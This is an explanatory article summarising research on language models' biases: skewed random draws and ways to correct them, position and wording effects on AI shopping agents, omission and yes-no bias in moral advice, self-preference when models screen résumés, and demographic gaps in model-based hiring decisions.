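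For random picks, post-training amplifies a direction set in pretraining and also adds a tendency that base models lack, to avoid round numbers. When the range ran to 100, the base models typically gave the multiples of ten from 10 to 90 about 92 percent of their fair share, while the tuned models gave them almost none. Round numbers don't look random, so the people who write or rate example answers may avoid them, but Ansari's comparison can't show which training examples produced the tendency.

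Using a base model isn't a complete solution. Ansari's base models already chose the lowest and highest numbers only 30 to 60 percent as often as the numbers between them.

### Taking the draw out of the model

The most reliable remedy is to have a program make the draw. But when Gu and colleagues let Gemini models write and run Python, the models got repeated results even though they called the right function. Each call ran in a fresh environment, probably with the same seed, the starting number from which a generator computes its sequence. Telling the models to take the seed from the clock solved this for Gemini 3.0 Pro, but Gemini 2.5 sometimes left out the necessary line. Calls made at almost the same moment could still bias the results. The model also has to write and run code for every draw. Gu and colleagues recommend giving the model access to one generator that keeps its place in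 the sequence between calls.

An operator can also draw a random number first and put it in the prompt, which turns the choice into a calculation with a right answer. Given 0.639 and a list of seven colours, Qwen3-32B multiplied the number by seven, rounded the result down to 4 and, counting from zero, chose the fifth colour. To draw from a bell curve, the model finds the value below which that fraction of the curve's area lies. In the Qwen3 family, models with at least 4 billion weights passed the tests for digits using this method, and those with at least 8 billion also passed for the bell curve. Larger models could also handle uneven odds and a mixture of two bell curves. Each draw requires some extra reasoning and a new random number from outside the model.

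Models can work through a random number generator's code without running it if the prompt supplies the code and a seed. Qwen3-8B got the correct digit 97.5 percent of the time. Sampling from a bell curve was harder because it needs two random numbers, and computing the second meant multiplying numbers too large for the models to handle accurately. When the models had to choose their own seeds, the bias returned because they chose some seeds more often than others.

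### Showing the earlier draws

A model that can see all its earlier draws can correct an imbalance. This gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a reasonably even spread over the digits, but it didn't work well for bell curves. Showing the model only its last draw made the results worse, and it mostly jumped between 7 and 1 or 2. The method is slow because the draws have to be made one at a time.

Even with the full history, the model tended to avoid repeating the digit it had just drawn. A patrol agent that did the same could visit all four servers equally often and still be predictable, because an attacker could strike the server it had just left.

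Asking for all the draws in one reply is faster but has similar faults. Models often returned the wrong number of values, and some repeated a pattern every ten values. Zhao and colleagues found that the median model passed on one of the 15 distributions this way, and the best passed on six.

### Accepting or rejecting a coin flip

Rejection sampling is a standard way to turn draws from one distribution into draws from another. Suppose a coin should land heads 25 percent of the time, but only a fair coin is available. The method flips the fair coin and keeps each result x with probability

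A(x) = P(x) / (M × Q(x))

P is the target probability, Q is the fair coin's probability, and M is the largest value of P/Q, here 0.75 / 0.5 = 1.5. The method therefore keeps every tail but only a third of the heads. Out of 120 flips, it keeps 60 tails and 20 heads, so 25 percent of the kept results are heads.

In *Flipping Against All Odds*, Xiao, Zenn and colleagues (2025) asked four language models to simulate 101 coins, from one that never lands heads to one that always does. When the models generated the flips themselves, the share of heads was off by about 20 percentage points on average. The researchers also tried rejection sampling, in which a program flipped a fair coin and the model decided whether to keep each result. This reduced Llama 3.1 70B's error to 6 points, and the other models' errors mostly fell by more than half.

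This is surprising because the decision to keep a head is itself a random choice. But the fair coin has already supplied part of the randomness, and the model is almost perfect when the choice is certain, as with keeping every tail. If the model in the example kept half the heads instead of a third, an error of 17 points, the result would be 30 heads out of 90, or 33 percent, an error of 8 points. The wording of the prompt also helped, but less than the method.

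Rejection sampling helps less as the distribution becomes more complex. When Llama drew the number of heads in five coin flips, the method reduced its total error by only a third, from 4.08 to 2.74. Each draw needs up to two model calls on average, plus the outside coin flips. An operator who can run a program to flip the fair coin could usually have that program make the whole draw, so the method is mainly useful when only a fixed supply of fair flips is available.

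### Building randomness from a string

In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) ask the model to write a random string and calculate its choice from that, without an outside source of randomness. A common method is to add up the characters' numeric codes, divide by the number of options and use the remainder to pick one. For example, the codes for "K7m" are 75, 55 and 109, which add up to 239. In rock-paper-scissors, dividing that by 3 leaves a remainder of 2, which could stand for scissors.

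Adding many characters together can cancel their biases. If 30 percent of the probability would have to move to make each character's remainder evenly distributed among three options, adding 16 independent characters reduces that share to less than 0.03 percent. With target odds of 10, 20 and 70 percent, the method cut DeepSeek-R1's distance from the target from 49.5 to 4.3, compared with 2.9 for a random number generator. A model using the method also came out about even on average in rock-paper-scissors against ten bots built to exploit patterns, while a model simply told to play at random lost. The method requires extra reasoning, and models with fewer than about 8 billion weights often got the arithmetic wrong.

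But the guarantee depends on the strings varying. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-27B repeatedly started its strings with "K7mP9xQ2". If a model repeats a whole string, the same calculation gives the same choice. All six 2026 models in their test of random strings favoured certain characters, and Kimi K2.5 used only 29 of the 95 available. The single-string method also did poorly on continuous distributions such as the bell curve, which Misaki and Akiba hadn't designed it for.

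Guo and colleagues instead have the model write two strings and compare them character by character, recording a 1 when the first string's character has the higher character code and a 0 otherwise. If both characters come independently from the same biased source, each is equally likely to have the higher code, so the bias cancels except in ties, which always record a 0. The model then converts these bits into a number between 0 and 1 and uses it to pick a sample from the target distribution.

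They measured error as the largest gap, at any value, between the share of draws that fell below it and the share that should have. For Claude Opus 4.6 on the bell curve, the error was 0.65 when the model drew directly, 0.48 with one string and 0.17 with two. Two strings gave the lowest error in 24 of 25 combinations of model and distribution. With 200 draws, a perfect sampler's error would usually be below 0.096. Qwen3.5-27B met that standard on all five distributions and Claude Opus 4.6 on none. A simpler version of the method put between 24 and 26 percent of the quiz answers at each letter. The method uses many more tokens than a direct answer, and Guo and colleagues warn against using it for security, which rules out using it for the patrol agent.

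### Training a model to draw

*Sample What You Say* changes the model's weights instead. The model makes 64 draws for each prompt, and the reward for each draw is twice the result of subtracting its outcome's frequency among the other 63 draws from that outcome's target frequency. If heads should come up 30 percent of the time but makes up half of the other draws, the reward for a head is 2 × (0.3 − 0.5) = −0.4, and training makes heads less likely.

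About an hour of training on one graphics processor removed 36 percent of Qwen2.5-1.5B's error on kinds of distribution that it hadn't trained on, and hardly changed its scores on tests of general knowledge and following instructions. Training the model directly on the stated probabilities removed 31 percent of the error, but its score for following instructions fell from 51 to 28 percent. The experiment covered only one small model, so it doesn't show whether developers could add the first kind of training to a commercial assistant with as little effect on its other abilities.

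## What sways a model's choice besides the merits?

A model asked to pick a random direction from a list tends to choose a word from the middle. This habit can lead to a worse choice only when the options differ in quality. Experiments have found three influences on a model's choice that may have little to do with merit: the order of the options, the wording of the question or the options, and who wrote the text that the model is judging.

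### Eight products on a page

In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) measured how a product's position on the page affects a model's choice, using a mock online shop called ACES. Its results page shows eight products of one kind in two rows of four. The model gets a screenshot and buys one product for a typical person with no special requirements. The researchers used eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and made 500 random versions of the page for each kind. In every version they shuffled the products, altered the prices, ratings and review counts, and gave some products tags such as "Sponsored" or "Overall Pick". Because the positions were random, better products were no more likely to be at the top, so any consistent preference for the top must come from the position itself.

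They analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics for working out what drives a choice among several options. It gives each product a utility, a number for how strongly the product attracts the buyer:

utility = row + column + tags + a × ln(price) + b × rating + c × ln(number of reviews) + product

The last term covers anything else that attracts the buyer to that particular product, such as its brand. The probability of choosing product j is then

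P(j) = exp(U_j) / (exp(U_1) + … + exp(U_8))

This is the softmax formula again, applied to products instead of tokens. The researchers fitted the coefficients to the observed choices, so the coefficients summarise the language model's behaviour and are not numbers inside it.

For GPT-4.1, being in the top row adds 1.045 to a product's utility compared with the bottom row, and being in the first column adds 1.122 compared with the fourth. The second and third columns differ from the fourth by less than 0.02. If eight products in two rows of four are otherwise identical, the top-left product's utility is 2.167 higher than the bottom-right product's, which makes it 8.73 times as likely to be chosen. The top-left product would get 37 percent of the choices and the bottom-right product 4 percent, whereas equal treatment would give each product 12.5 percent.

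| GPT-4.1 | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 37.4% | 12.4% | 12.0% | 12.2% |
| Bottom row | 13.1% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 4.3% |

The other two models in this experiment also favoured the top row, but they preferred different columns. Claude Sonnet 4 preferred the middle two, and its coefficients give the top-left product only 11 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash preferred the third and fourth, so no single position is best for all AI buyers. The models still favoured certain positions when they received the products as a plain text list, so misreading the screenshot isn't the cause. In that list, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 favoured the first position, and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured the third.

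The same coefficients can express the effect of position as a change in price. GPT-4.1's price coefficient is −1.612, and 1.045 / 1.612 is 0.648. Since e^0.648 is 1.91, a seller who moved from the bottom row to the top could charge 91 percent more and expect the same sales. The figure is 113 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 17 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The 91 and 113 percent figures lie beyond most of the data, since the random price changes in the experiment seldom came close to doubling a price.

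### When one option is plainly better

Those figures suggest that GPT-4.1 would shrug off a modest saving, but it doesn't always. Allouah and colleagues also made pages of eight identical products, one of which was slightly cheaper or slightly better rated, so that there was a single right answer. A buyer choosing at random would miss it 87.5 percent of the time. The models missed it this often:

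| Model | One product 1% cheaper | One product 10% cheaper | One product rated 0.1 higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 63.7% | 32.5% | 57.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| GPT-4o | 25.8% | 6.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9.3% | 1.2% | 15.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

When the products were identical except for a 10 percent discount on one, GPT-4.1 chose the discounted one 98.8 percent of the time, whereas its logit coefficients predict about 14 percent. The prediction fails because the coefficients come from pages where the products differed in many ways at once, so one product's lower price competed with another's better reviews or better-known brand. The 37 and 4 percent figures are best read as describing how GPT-4.1 chooses between different products with about equal appeal. Such choices are common in real shops, but the figures don't apply to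 a page where one product is clearly the best buy.

Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, reached a compatible result with just two products. They raised the price of one until the model chose it only half the time, and took the increase as the value of whatever advantage that product had. When the products were identical and equally priced, every model nearly always chose the one listed first. But in models that were highly sensitive to price, first place was worth at most 3.2 percent of the price, so order mostly served to break ties. First place was worth 14 percent on GPT-4o mini and more than 80 percent on two small models that hardly reacted to price.

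Newer models generally did better in the tests with one right answer, but not every new version improved on the last. Claude Sonnet 3.7 overlooked the higher rating 6.7 percent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4 did so far more often. When explaining wrong choices, models sometimes described all eight products as the same. Sometimes they mentioned the lower price but attributed it to a display error, or stated a preference for the "standard" price. Missing a 1 percent saving costs a shopper very little, so the failures at 10 percent are more serious, and these had nearly disappeared among the three newest models.

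Models also chose well when the instructions were clear. When the prompt set a budget or named a brand, and only one product fitted, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash always chose it. When the prompt named a colour, Claude Sonnet 4 chose wrongly 3.8 percent of the time, while the other two made no errors.

### Telling the model to ignore position

Allouah and colleagues tried to reduce position bias by adding a sentence that told the model not to let a product's position influence it. The position coefficients for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 didn't change by a statistically significant amount. Gemini 2.5 Flash's coefficient for the top row fell from 0.659 to 0.420, but its coefficient for the third column rose from 0.092 to 0.297.

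A second prompt also told the model to put price first, which moved GPT-4.1's price coefficient from −1.586 to −9.243. A 10 percent price cut then raised the odds of choosing a product by 165 percent, though some position bias remained. It makes sense that the two prompts had different effects, because putting price first gives the model a way to choose between nearly equal products, which ignoring position does not.

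The lean can also change when a model is updated. During the experiments, Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release. The preview had leaned very slightly towards the bottom row, with a coefficient of −0.071, while the release leaned clearly towards the top, at 0.586. Although the products were the same, a different office lamp and a different toilet paper became the best sellers, and one fitness watch's share fell by about 25 percentage points. A correction tuned to one version of a model, such as a fixed discount for the top row, could therefore worsen the bias after an update.

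### Newer models and longer searches

Position effects have persisted beyond the models of 2025. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, a later poster on the ACES project by Besbes, Kanoria and colleagues, covers GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview and again reports position effects that differ from model to model. MIT Media Lab researchers ran more than 80,000 shopping experiments on 17 models and found that order, price, ratings and small nudges all strongly influenced the models' choices.

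Reasoning appears to reduce the effect of position on a model's choice. The original ACES experiments left reasoning off, on the grounds that shoppers want quick answers. Wadi and Ma (2026) varied the reasoning effort of five models over 7,000 shopping sessions and found that position affected the final choice mainly at the lower settings.

But position can affect which products the model looks at before it chooses. Wadi and Ma's models were less likely to inspect listings further down the ranking, though they searched more widely than human shoppers do. In *CAVEAT* (2026), GPT-5.6-Sol-low made the best available purchase in all 60 runs on a neutral site. It did so in 45 of 60 runs when the site ranked certain products higher for its own benefit, and in 38 of 60 when the site gave certain products sponsored placements. *CAVEAT* attributes both drops to the model ending its search too early.

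In ACES, which tested the label alone with all eight products in view, a "Sponsored" tag made a product slightly less attractive. If the model had a 10 percent chance of choosing a product, the tag lowered that chance to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent, depending on the model. This need not conflict with the earlier result, because an advertiser also buys a prominent place, and on a site with many pages that place can determine whether the model ever sees the rivals.

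### Averaging over orders

The standard remedy for position bias is to ask the model several times with the options in different orders and combine the answers. Eight products have 40,320 possible orders, but rotating the list by one place after each call puts every product in every position once in only eight calls.

Suppose supplier A is somewhat better than supplier B, with a lead of 0.5 in utility, and that being listed first adds 1. When A is listed first, its lead is 1.5 and the model chooses it 82 percent of the time. When A is listed second, it is 0.5 behind and the model chooses it 38 percent of the time. The average is 60 percent, close to the 62 percent that A would get on merit alone. If the software always takes the model's top choice, however, whichever supplier is listed first wins, so the two tie despite A's advantage. Averaging probabilities, or many draws, is therefore better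 than averaging single top choices.

A tie after averaging can also mean that the model didn't compare the options. Llama-3.1-8B chose the first product in about 97 percent of Buecheler and colleagues' trials. Averaged over both orders, that comes to an even split, the same result as if it had rated the two products equal. Counting reversals separates the two cases. A model that always takes the first option changes its choice every time the order changes, while one that picks at random between equal options changes it about half the time.

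Using one random order per user takes less computation. It is fair to sellers in the long run, since each gets the good positions equally often, but any one user's purchase still depends partly on luck. Both methods require control over the list. An employer comparing five quotations can shuffle them, but a shopping agent on a retailer's site first has to collect the listings, and if it stops after the first page, shuffling won't add the products on later pages.

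### Asking whether to act or to refrain

The wording of a question can reverse a model's advice even when the facts and options are the same. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct with 285 people on 22 problems. The models were more altruistic than the people on the nine collective problems, such as saving water in a drought. On the other 13, which were moral dilemmas such as whether to expose wrongdoing at work, the models favoured doing nothing more strongly than people did, even when acting would help more people.

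This preference is called omission bias, the tendency to judge a harmful action as worse than an equally harmful failure to act. People have it too. In a second study, with 474 new participants and rewritten dilemmas, all the models except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no", whichever course of action the question proposed. People didn't share this second bias.

Suppose an accountant discovers a fraud and asks a model either "Should I report it?" or "Should I keep quiet?" An adviser with a consistent view would answer "yes" to one question and "no" to the other. A model with a strong lean towards "no" answers "no" to both, so it advises her to keep quiet if she asks the first question and to report the fraud if she asks the second.

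In an admissions experiment that Buecheler and colleagues cite, GPT-4 admitted 37.5 percent of candidates when the prompt was about admitting them and 78 percent when it was about rejecting them. Each framing moved the result about 20 points from the average of 58 percent, in the direction that a lean towards answering "no" would produce.

Giving the accountant contradictory answers about the same act is a fault on any view of ethics, but a preference for inaction is a fault only if acting was the better course. This preference was stronger in the models than in people, which doesn't show that the models were wrong, since an adviser who knows little about someone's circumstances may have good reason to be cautious. The finding also comes from models giving advice, and may not hold for a model playing a head of state in a wargame.

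*OMIT the Action* (2026), a later study of omission bias, criticises the measurement for relying on 13 pairs of scenarios taken from research on people, covering few model families, and testing only one kind of moral conflict, between good consequences and moral rules. However, Cheung and colleagues also found both biases when they tested models on everyday dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined earlier work on models' moral preferences and found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter the answers. It concluded that the earlier findings could not stand. Any figure for a model's omission bias may therefore partly reflect the format of the questions.

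### Evidence that post-training adds both biases

Cheung and colleagues also compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The version tuned for use as a chatbot showed strong omission and yes-no biases, while the base model and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments, showed neither (Dolan, 2025, *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*). This suggests that post-training for chat produced the biases in that family, and the Centaur result shows that further training doesn't have to produce them.

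Maier blames a reliance on people's ratings of how good a response is. Ratings could plausibly miss the yes-no bias because each answer can look good by itself. A rater who sees a sensible "no" to "Should I report it?" can't tell that the model also answers "no" to "Should I keep quiet?" But the comparison covers only one model family and treats all of chat training as a single step, so the example answers used in training could be responsible instead of the ratings. GPT-4o also went through post-training, but it had the omission bias without the lean towards "no".

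### The wording of the options

Sellers write their own listings, and some phrasings sway a model more than the information in them warrants. Buecheler and colleagues described one product with the line "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" and an equivalent product with "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two lines state the same fact, but GPT-4o kept choosing the first product until it cost 22 percent more. The figure was about 8 percent for a Claude Sonnet model and zero for Llama-3.3-70B. Restating a percentage as a fraction had no effect on GPT-4o.

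Other lines only broke ties. At equal prices, GPT-4o chose the product labeled "Only a few left in stock" 95 percent of the time, but a price difference of 1.6 percent cancelled the effect. An expert's recommendation was worth about 20 percent of the price of headphones. That may be reasonable, since a recommendation is evidence of quality, and GPT-4o gave it less weight when the expertise was less relevant. A recommendation from audio experts was worth only 2 percent of the price of a coffee machine.

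Most of these prices come from models that are no longer current, but wording still affects newer models' choices. *LLMs Struggle to Rank Products Robustly* covered ten kinds of product and tested 19 techniques that writers of product comparisons use to influence readers. The techniques changed how all seven models, including GPT-5.4, ranked the products. Sellers can also use a model to find persuasive wording. When Allouah and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rewrite one product's title from its real features, the product's market share rose by an average of 3 to 6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. Most rewrites made no significant difference, but one mousepad gained 22 points.

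### Asking both ways

The remedy for yes-or-no questions is to ask them in two opposite phrasings. If the model advises reporting the fraud under both, its lean towards "no" can't explain the advice. If the answers conflict, the model has no stable view, which is more useful to know than either answer alone. Averaging over many cases also cancels the lean, as with the admissions figures.

None of this removes omission bias, because a model that favours inaction does so under both phrasings and passes the check. One can describe both courses as actions ("report it to the board", "say nothing and stay in the job") and ask the model to choose between them, but that turns the question into a list, which brings back position bias and the effect of labels. Testing two phrasings, two orders and two sets of labels already takes eight calls, and agreement across all eight would show only that the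 preference is stable.

Asking both ways also doesn't help against a seller's wording, because the buyer doesn't write the listings. A buyer could copy the facts from every listing into one table, with columns such as price, rating and return rate, before the model compares them. That should remove differences in wording such as "keep" versus "return", but it would also discard any information that has no column.

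### A preference for the model's own writing

A model's choice can also depend on who wrote the text it is judging. Self-preference, a model's tendency to favor its own writing, is a problem in hiring because applicants use models to polish their résumés and employers use models to screen them. Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tested for it on 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were in wide use. They removed each résumé's opening summary and had a model write a new one, within a set range of lengths, from the rest of the résumé. The same model then chose the stronger of the two summaries, which were unlabeled and in random order. Both summaries described the same person, so this preference is separate from any difference in how models treat applicants by race or sex.

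The researchers measured the bias as how often a model chose its own summary minus how often it chose the human one. After they adjusted for measurable differences in quality, the gap was between 67 and 82 points for the five largest models. GPT-4o had the largest gap, choosing its own summary 91 percent of the time and the human one 9 percent. The gap was 28 points for Mistral-7B and 12 for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. The smallest Llama, with 1 billion weights, showed no significant preference for its own text.

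A model may choose its own summaries because they are better, and this is hard to rule out. The statistical controls covered length, tone, grammar and overlap with the rest of the résumé, none of which fully captures clarity. The researchers therefore asked 18 people to judge pairs without knowing who had written each summary. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B still tended to choose their own summaries when people had preferred the human one. This evidence is more convincing than the statistical controls, but it rests on only three people per comparison, with 30 pairs each.

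These pairs had no differences between candidates that could outweigh the writing, so the researchers also simulated shortlists in which a model picked four résumés from ten. Each pool held five different candidates, with a human-written and a model-written version of each résumé. Depending on the occupation, versions written by the model doing the screening were 23 to 60 percent more likely to make the shortlist than the human-written ones. The advantage was largest in sales and accounting. So the preference persists with some real variation among candidates, though the experiment didn't measure how much better a candidate with a self-written résumé has to be to overcome it.

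### Recognition or predictability?

Xu and colleagues explain the bias by self-recognition. They cite earlier work in which models could tell their own text from other text, and the models that were better at this favoured their own text more. Larger models tend to recognise their own text better, which would fit the pattern across model sizes.

Another explanation is that models favour text they can easily predict. A model can easily predict its own prose, so it would favour that prose even without recognising it as its own. It would also favour any other text that was easy to predict, including text by another model or by a person who writes very conventionally.

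Simple self-recognition doesn't explain the comparisons between models well. With quality controlled, DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B by only 12 and 15.5 points, far less than its preference for them over human writing. GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own, which a judge might do if it favoured a polished, conventional style, but not if it rewarded its own style above all. However, Xu and colleagues didn't measure how predictable each summary was to the model judging it, so their results don't establish that a preference for conventional style is the cause. A direct test would use pairs of human-written summaries of equal quality, one more predictable to the model than the other, so that neither was the model's own work.

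### Hiding the source

The usual way to hide a source from a judge is to remove names and labels, but the summaries in this experiment had none, and the clues to the source were in the prose. Xu and colleagues told the models to judge only the content and not to consider or infer whether a person or an AI had written each summary. Llama 3.3 70B's gap fell from 79 to 30 points, GPT-4o's from 82 to 61, and DeepSeek-V3's from 72 to 60. GPT-4o still chose its own version about four times out of five. The instruction works better than telling a shopping model to ignore position, perhaps because it also gives the model something else to judge.

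The researchers also tried a majority vote among the original judge and two small Llama models that showed little self-preference. This reduced the gap to between 23 and 30 points for all three large models, but much of that improvement could come from noise. If the two extra judges flipped coins, they would agree with each other half the time and decide the result, and the first judge would decide the rest. The panel's gap would then be exactly half the original. For GPT-4o, that would be a fall from 82 points to 41, compared with the 30 that the researchers measured. An employer can't learn from the gap alone whether the panel picks the better summary more often, and a panel that is fairer because two of its members choose almost at random will also turn away more of the strong candidates.

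## Do models treat job applicants differently by group?

Self-preference helps applicants whose résumés came from the same model that screens them. A model may also favour or penalise applicants for their sex, race, age or disability. Hiring is the most studied decision that models make about people, but the results conflict. A 2024 study found that models preferred White and male names, while most later studies of chat assistants found that these assistants tend to favour women, and often Black applicants too.

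### Matched applications

Economists developed the standard method to test human employers. They send out pairs of invented applications that differ only in a signal of group membership, usually the name, and count the callbacks. Qualifications are the same within each pair, so they can't explain a difference in callbacks. In the best-known American experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that applications with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

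In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the method to 14 language models. They made four pairs of candidates for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, 24,024 pairs in all. Each model, run at a temperature of zero, saw one candidate at a time and answered "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

In most pairs, both candidates get the same answer, so the gap depends on the few pairs that split. With GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, only the White-named candidate got a "yes" in 953 pairs, and only the Black-named candidate did in 443. The difference of 510 is 2.12 percent of all pairs, so the gap is 2.12 percentage points. If race made no difference, the 1,396 split pairs should divide about evenly, like coin flips. McNemar's test measures how far they are from doing so:

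(|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) = 186

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, so the lean is probably real. But it is small, because changing the name altered the answer in 5.8 percent of pairs, and nearly a third of those changes favoured the Black-named candidate.

### What the main studies found

Wilson and Caliskan (2024) at the University of Washington put 120 first names on résumés and had three models rank the résumés for more than 500 job listings in nine occupations. These were embedding models, which turn each text into a list of numbers and rank résumés by how close their numbers are to those of the listing. The models favoured Black-sounding names less than 10 percent of the time, according to Science News Explores' *AI job-screening tools are very prejudiced, study finds*, and never favoured Black men's names over White men's.

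Later studies mostly used chat models. *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2025) collected scores for about 361,000 résumés. *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions* (Rozado, 2026) asked models to choose between two matched CVs. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) used pairs too, but the candidates also differed in qualifications, so the study could compare the effect of a person's group with that of a year of education.

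Two studies from November 2026 covered more than the hiring decision. *Automating inequality?*, published in PNAS, had six models write 35,280 résumés for 98 occupations, then score them and suggest salaries. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 realistic résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six ethnic groups. They then asked five models for salary estimates, job suggestions and a short assessment.

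| Study | Models | Task | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Washington | 3 embedding models | Rank résumés for a listing | Female names favoured in 11% of cases |
| An and colleagues | 5, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o | Score a résumé | Higher scores for women, lower for Black men |
| Rozado | Chat and reasoning models | Choose between two CVs | Women preferred in every occupation, though not clearly for carpenters |
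| Gao and colleagues | 14, from 2023 to 2026 | Answer "yes" or "no" | GPT-3.5 favours White and male names; later models favour Black and female names or show no gap |
| Wang and colleagues | 20 post-trained, 9 base | Choose between two candidates | Post-trained models choose women 13% more often, Black candidates 8% more, disabled candidates 6% less |
| *Automating inequality?* | 6, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | Write, score and price résumés | Average score gap near zero, with opposite gaps by occupation |
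| Keita and colleagues | 5, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini | Estimate salaries | Men's estimates 1.0 to 2.8% higher |

A 13 percent advantage means a woman beats an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100. Wang and colleagues found that the advantage was worth about as much as one more year of education.

Human employers have a different pattern of bias. A review of 169 experiments that Wang and colleagues use for comparison found that Black applicants received 32 percent fewer positive responses than equally qualified White applicants. Disabled applicants received 41 percent fewer than applicants without disabilities, while women received 4 percent more than men. By this measure, the models penalize disabled applicants much less than employers do, and they favor Black applicants over White ones. The racial contrast is smaller if the benchmark is the largest experiment on big American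 companies, which found a gap of about 9 percent.

### Does the task explain the disagreement?

An embedding model only measures association, so if engineering jobs and men's names tend to appear in similar text, a man's name can move his résumé closer to an engineering job. A chat model generates an answer, and post-training shapes that answer. This difference could explain why the 2024 study found such a strong preference for men, but the later studies also used different models and résumés. GPT-3.5-turbo generated written answers in Gao and colleagues' test and still favoured White and male names, so asking for a written answer doesn't by itself reverse the bias.

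An and colleagues also tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, and their models favoured women, so the conflict can't come only from differences between models. The two studies used different résumés and job listings, and the models had to give a score in one study and answer "yes" or "no" in the other.

Whether an applicant's group is signalled by a name or stated outright matters less. A name also carries information about age, income and education, so a model that reacts to it may not be reacting to sex or race. But Gao and colleagues, who used names, and Wang and colleagues, who stated each candidate's sex and race, both found that recent models tend to favour women and Black applicants. *Automating inequality?* tested both signals. Antipov (2026) reports in *Топовые нейросети поймали на сексизме и занижении зарплат женщинам в ИТ* that with names instead of stated sex, five of its six models still suggested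 lower pay for women in occupations with a large pay gap, while GPT 5.4 did the opposite.

The type of answer requested seems to matter more. Both studies that asked for salaries found lower figures for women, even though models often favour women when choosing whom to interview. In *Automating inequality?*, the models suggested 1.6 percent less for women on average, or about $79 a month on a salary of $5,000. This may be because a salary figure is partly a prediction of what someone will earn, and women earn less on average, whereas an interview decision is more obviously a question of fairness. The lower figure could still do harm, because a woman who asks a model what salary to request may take the answer as an assessment of her worth.

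Keita and colleagues' salary gap also needs careful interpretation, because the male and female versions of each résumé were worded differently. In one example, the man was a "technical lead" and the woman a "people manager", which are different jobs with different pay. For 300 of the résumés, the researchers gave both versions the same wording and changed only the name, title and pronouns. The male details still raised the salary estimate in three of four models, but in only one of four when the models were told to act as a senior HR expert. Where the researchers detected this effect, it accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap.

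Realistic detail can also bring out a bias that a simpler test misses. Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions to avoid bias stopped working once the prompt contained realistic context. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, in favour of Black and female candidates.

The cut-off for an interview also affects how much bias a study finds. Suppose a woman's name adds one point to a score out of 100. If nearly everyone scores above 60 and the employer interviews anyone above 30, that point changes almost no decisions. If the employer interviews only those above 80 and many applicants score around 80, it changes many. The same bias can therefore look large in one study and disappear in another, which makes the percentages in the table hard to compare.

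### Opposite gaps that cancel

In *Automating inequality?*, women received scores about 2.7 percent lower than men's in occupations where fewer than a tenth of workers are women. Antipov reports that women had an advantage of about the same size in occupations where they hold more than 80 percent of the jobs. Averaged over all 98 occupations, the two differences nearly cancelled out. In the simulated hiring, women's lower scores in the most male-dominated occupations made them 4.8 percentage points less likely than men to reach the shortlist.

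Carlos Carrasco Farré of Toulouse Business School, quoted in SMC España's *El uso de la IA en procesos de selección reproduce desigualdades* (2026), thinks this explains why earlier studies contradicted each other. It probably explains some of the conflict, since a study of mostly male occupations would find a bias against women and a study of mostly female ones would find the reverse. But it doesn't fit Rozado's result, in which the models preferred women in every occupation. Wang and colleagues also found that the advantage for women grew with an occupation's pay, so it wasn't limited to low-paid, traditionally female jobs. An employer can't infer from any of these studies how a model will treat applicants for a particular job, and has to test the model on that job.

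The gap in scores had two sources. The models scored the same résumé differently when the researchers changed only the stated sex, and they had also included more about friendliness and helping colleagues in the résumés they wrote for women. Bot Mutiny's *Study Finds Gender Bias in AI Resume Writing and Screening* (2026) reports that a separate program could still identify the intended sex 81 percent of the time after the researchers removed names, pronouns and other direct references to sex. Hiding names therefore doesn't hide everything a model could react to. Applicants can help by giving the model detailed facts about their education and experience. This reduced the differences in what it wrote but didn't remove the bias in scoring.

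### Does post-training overcorrect?

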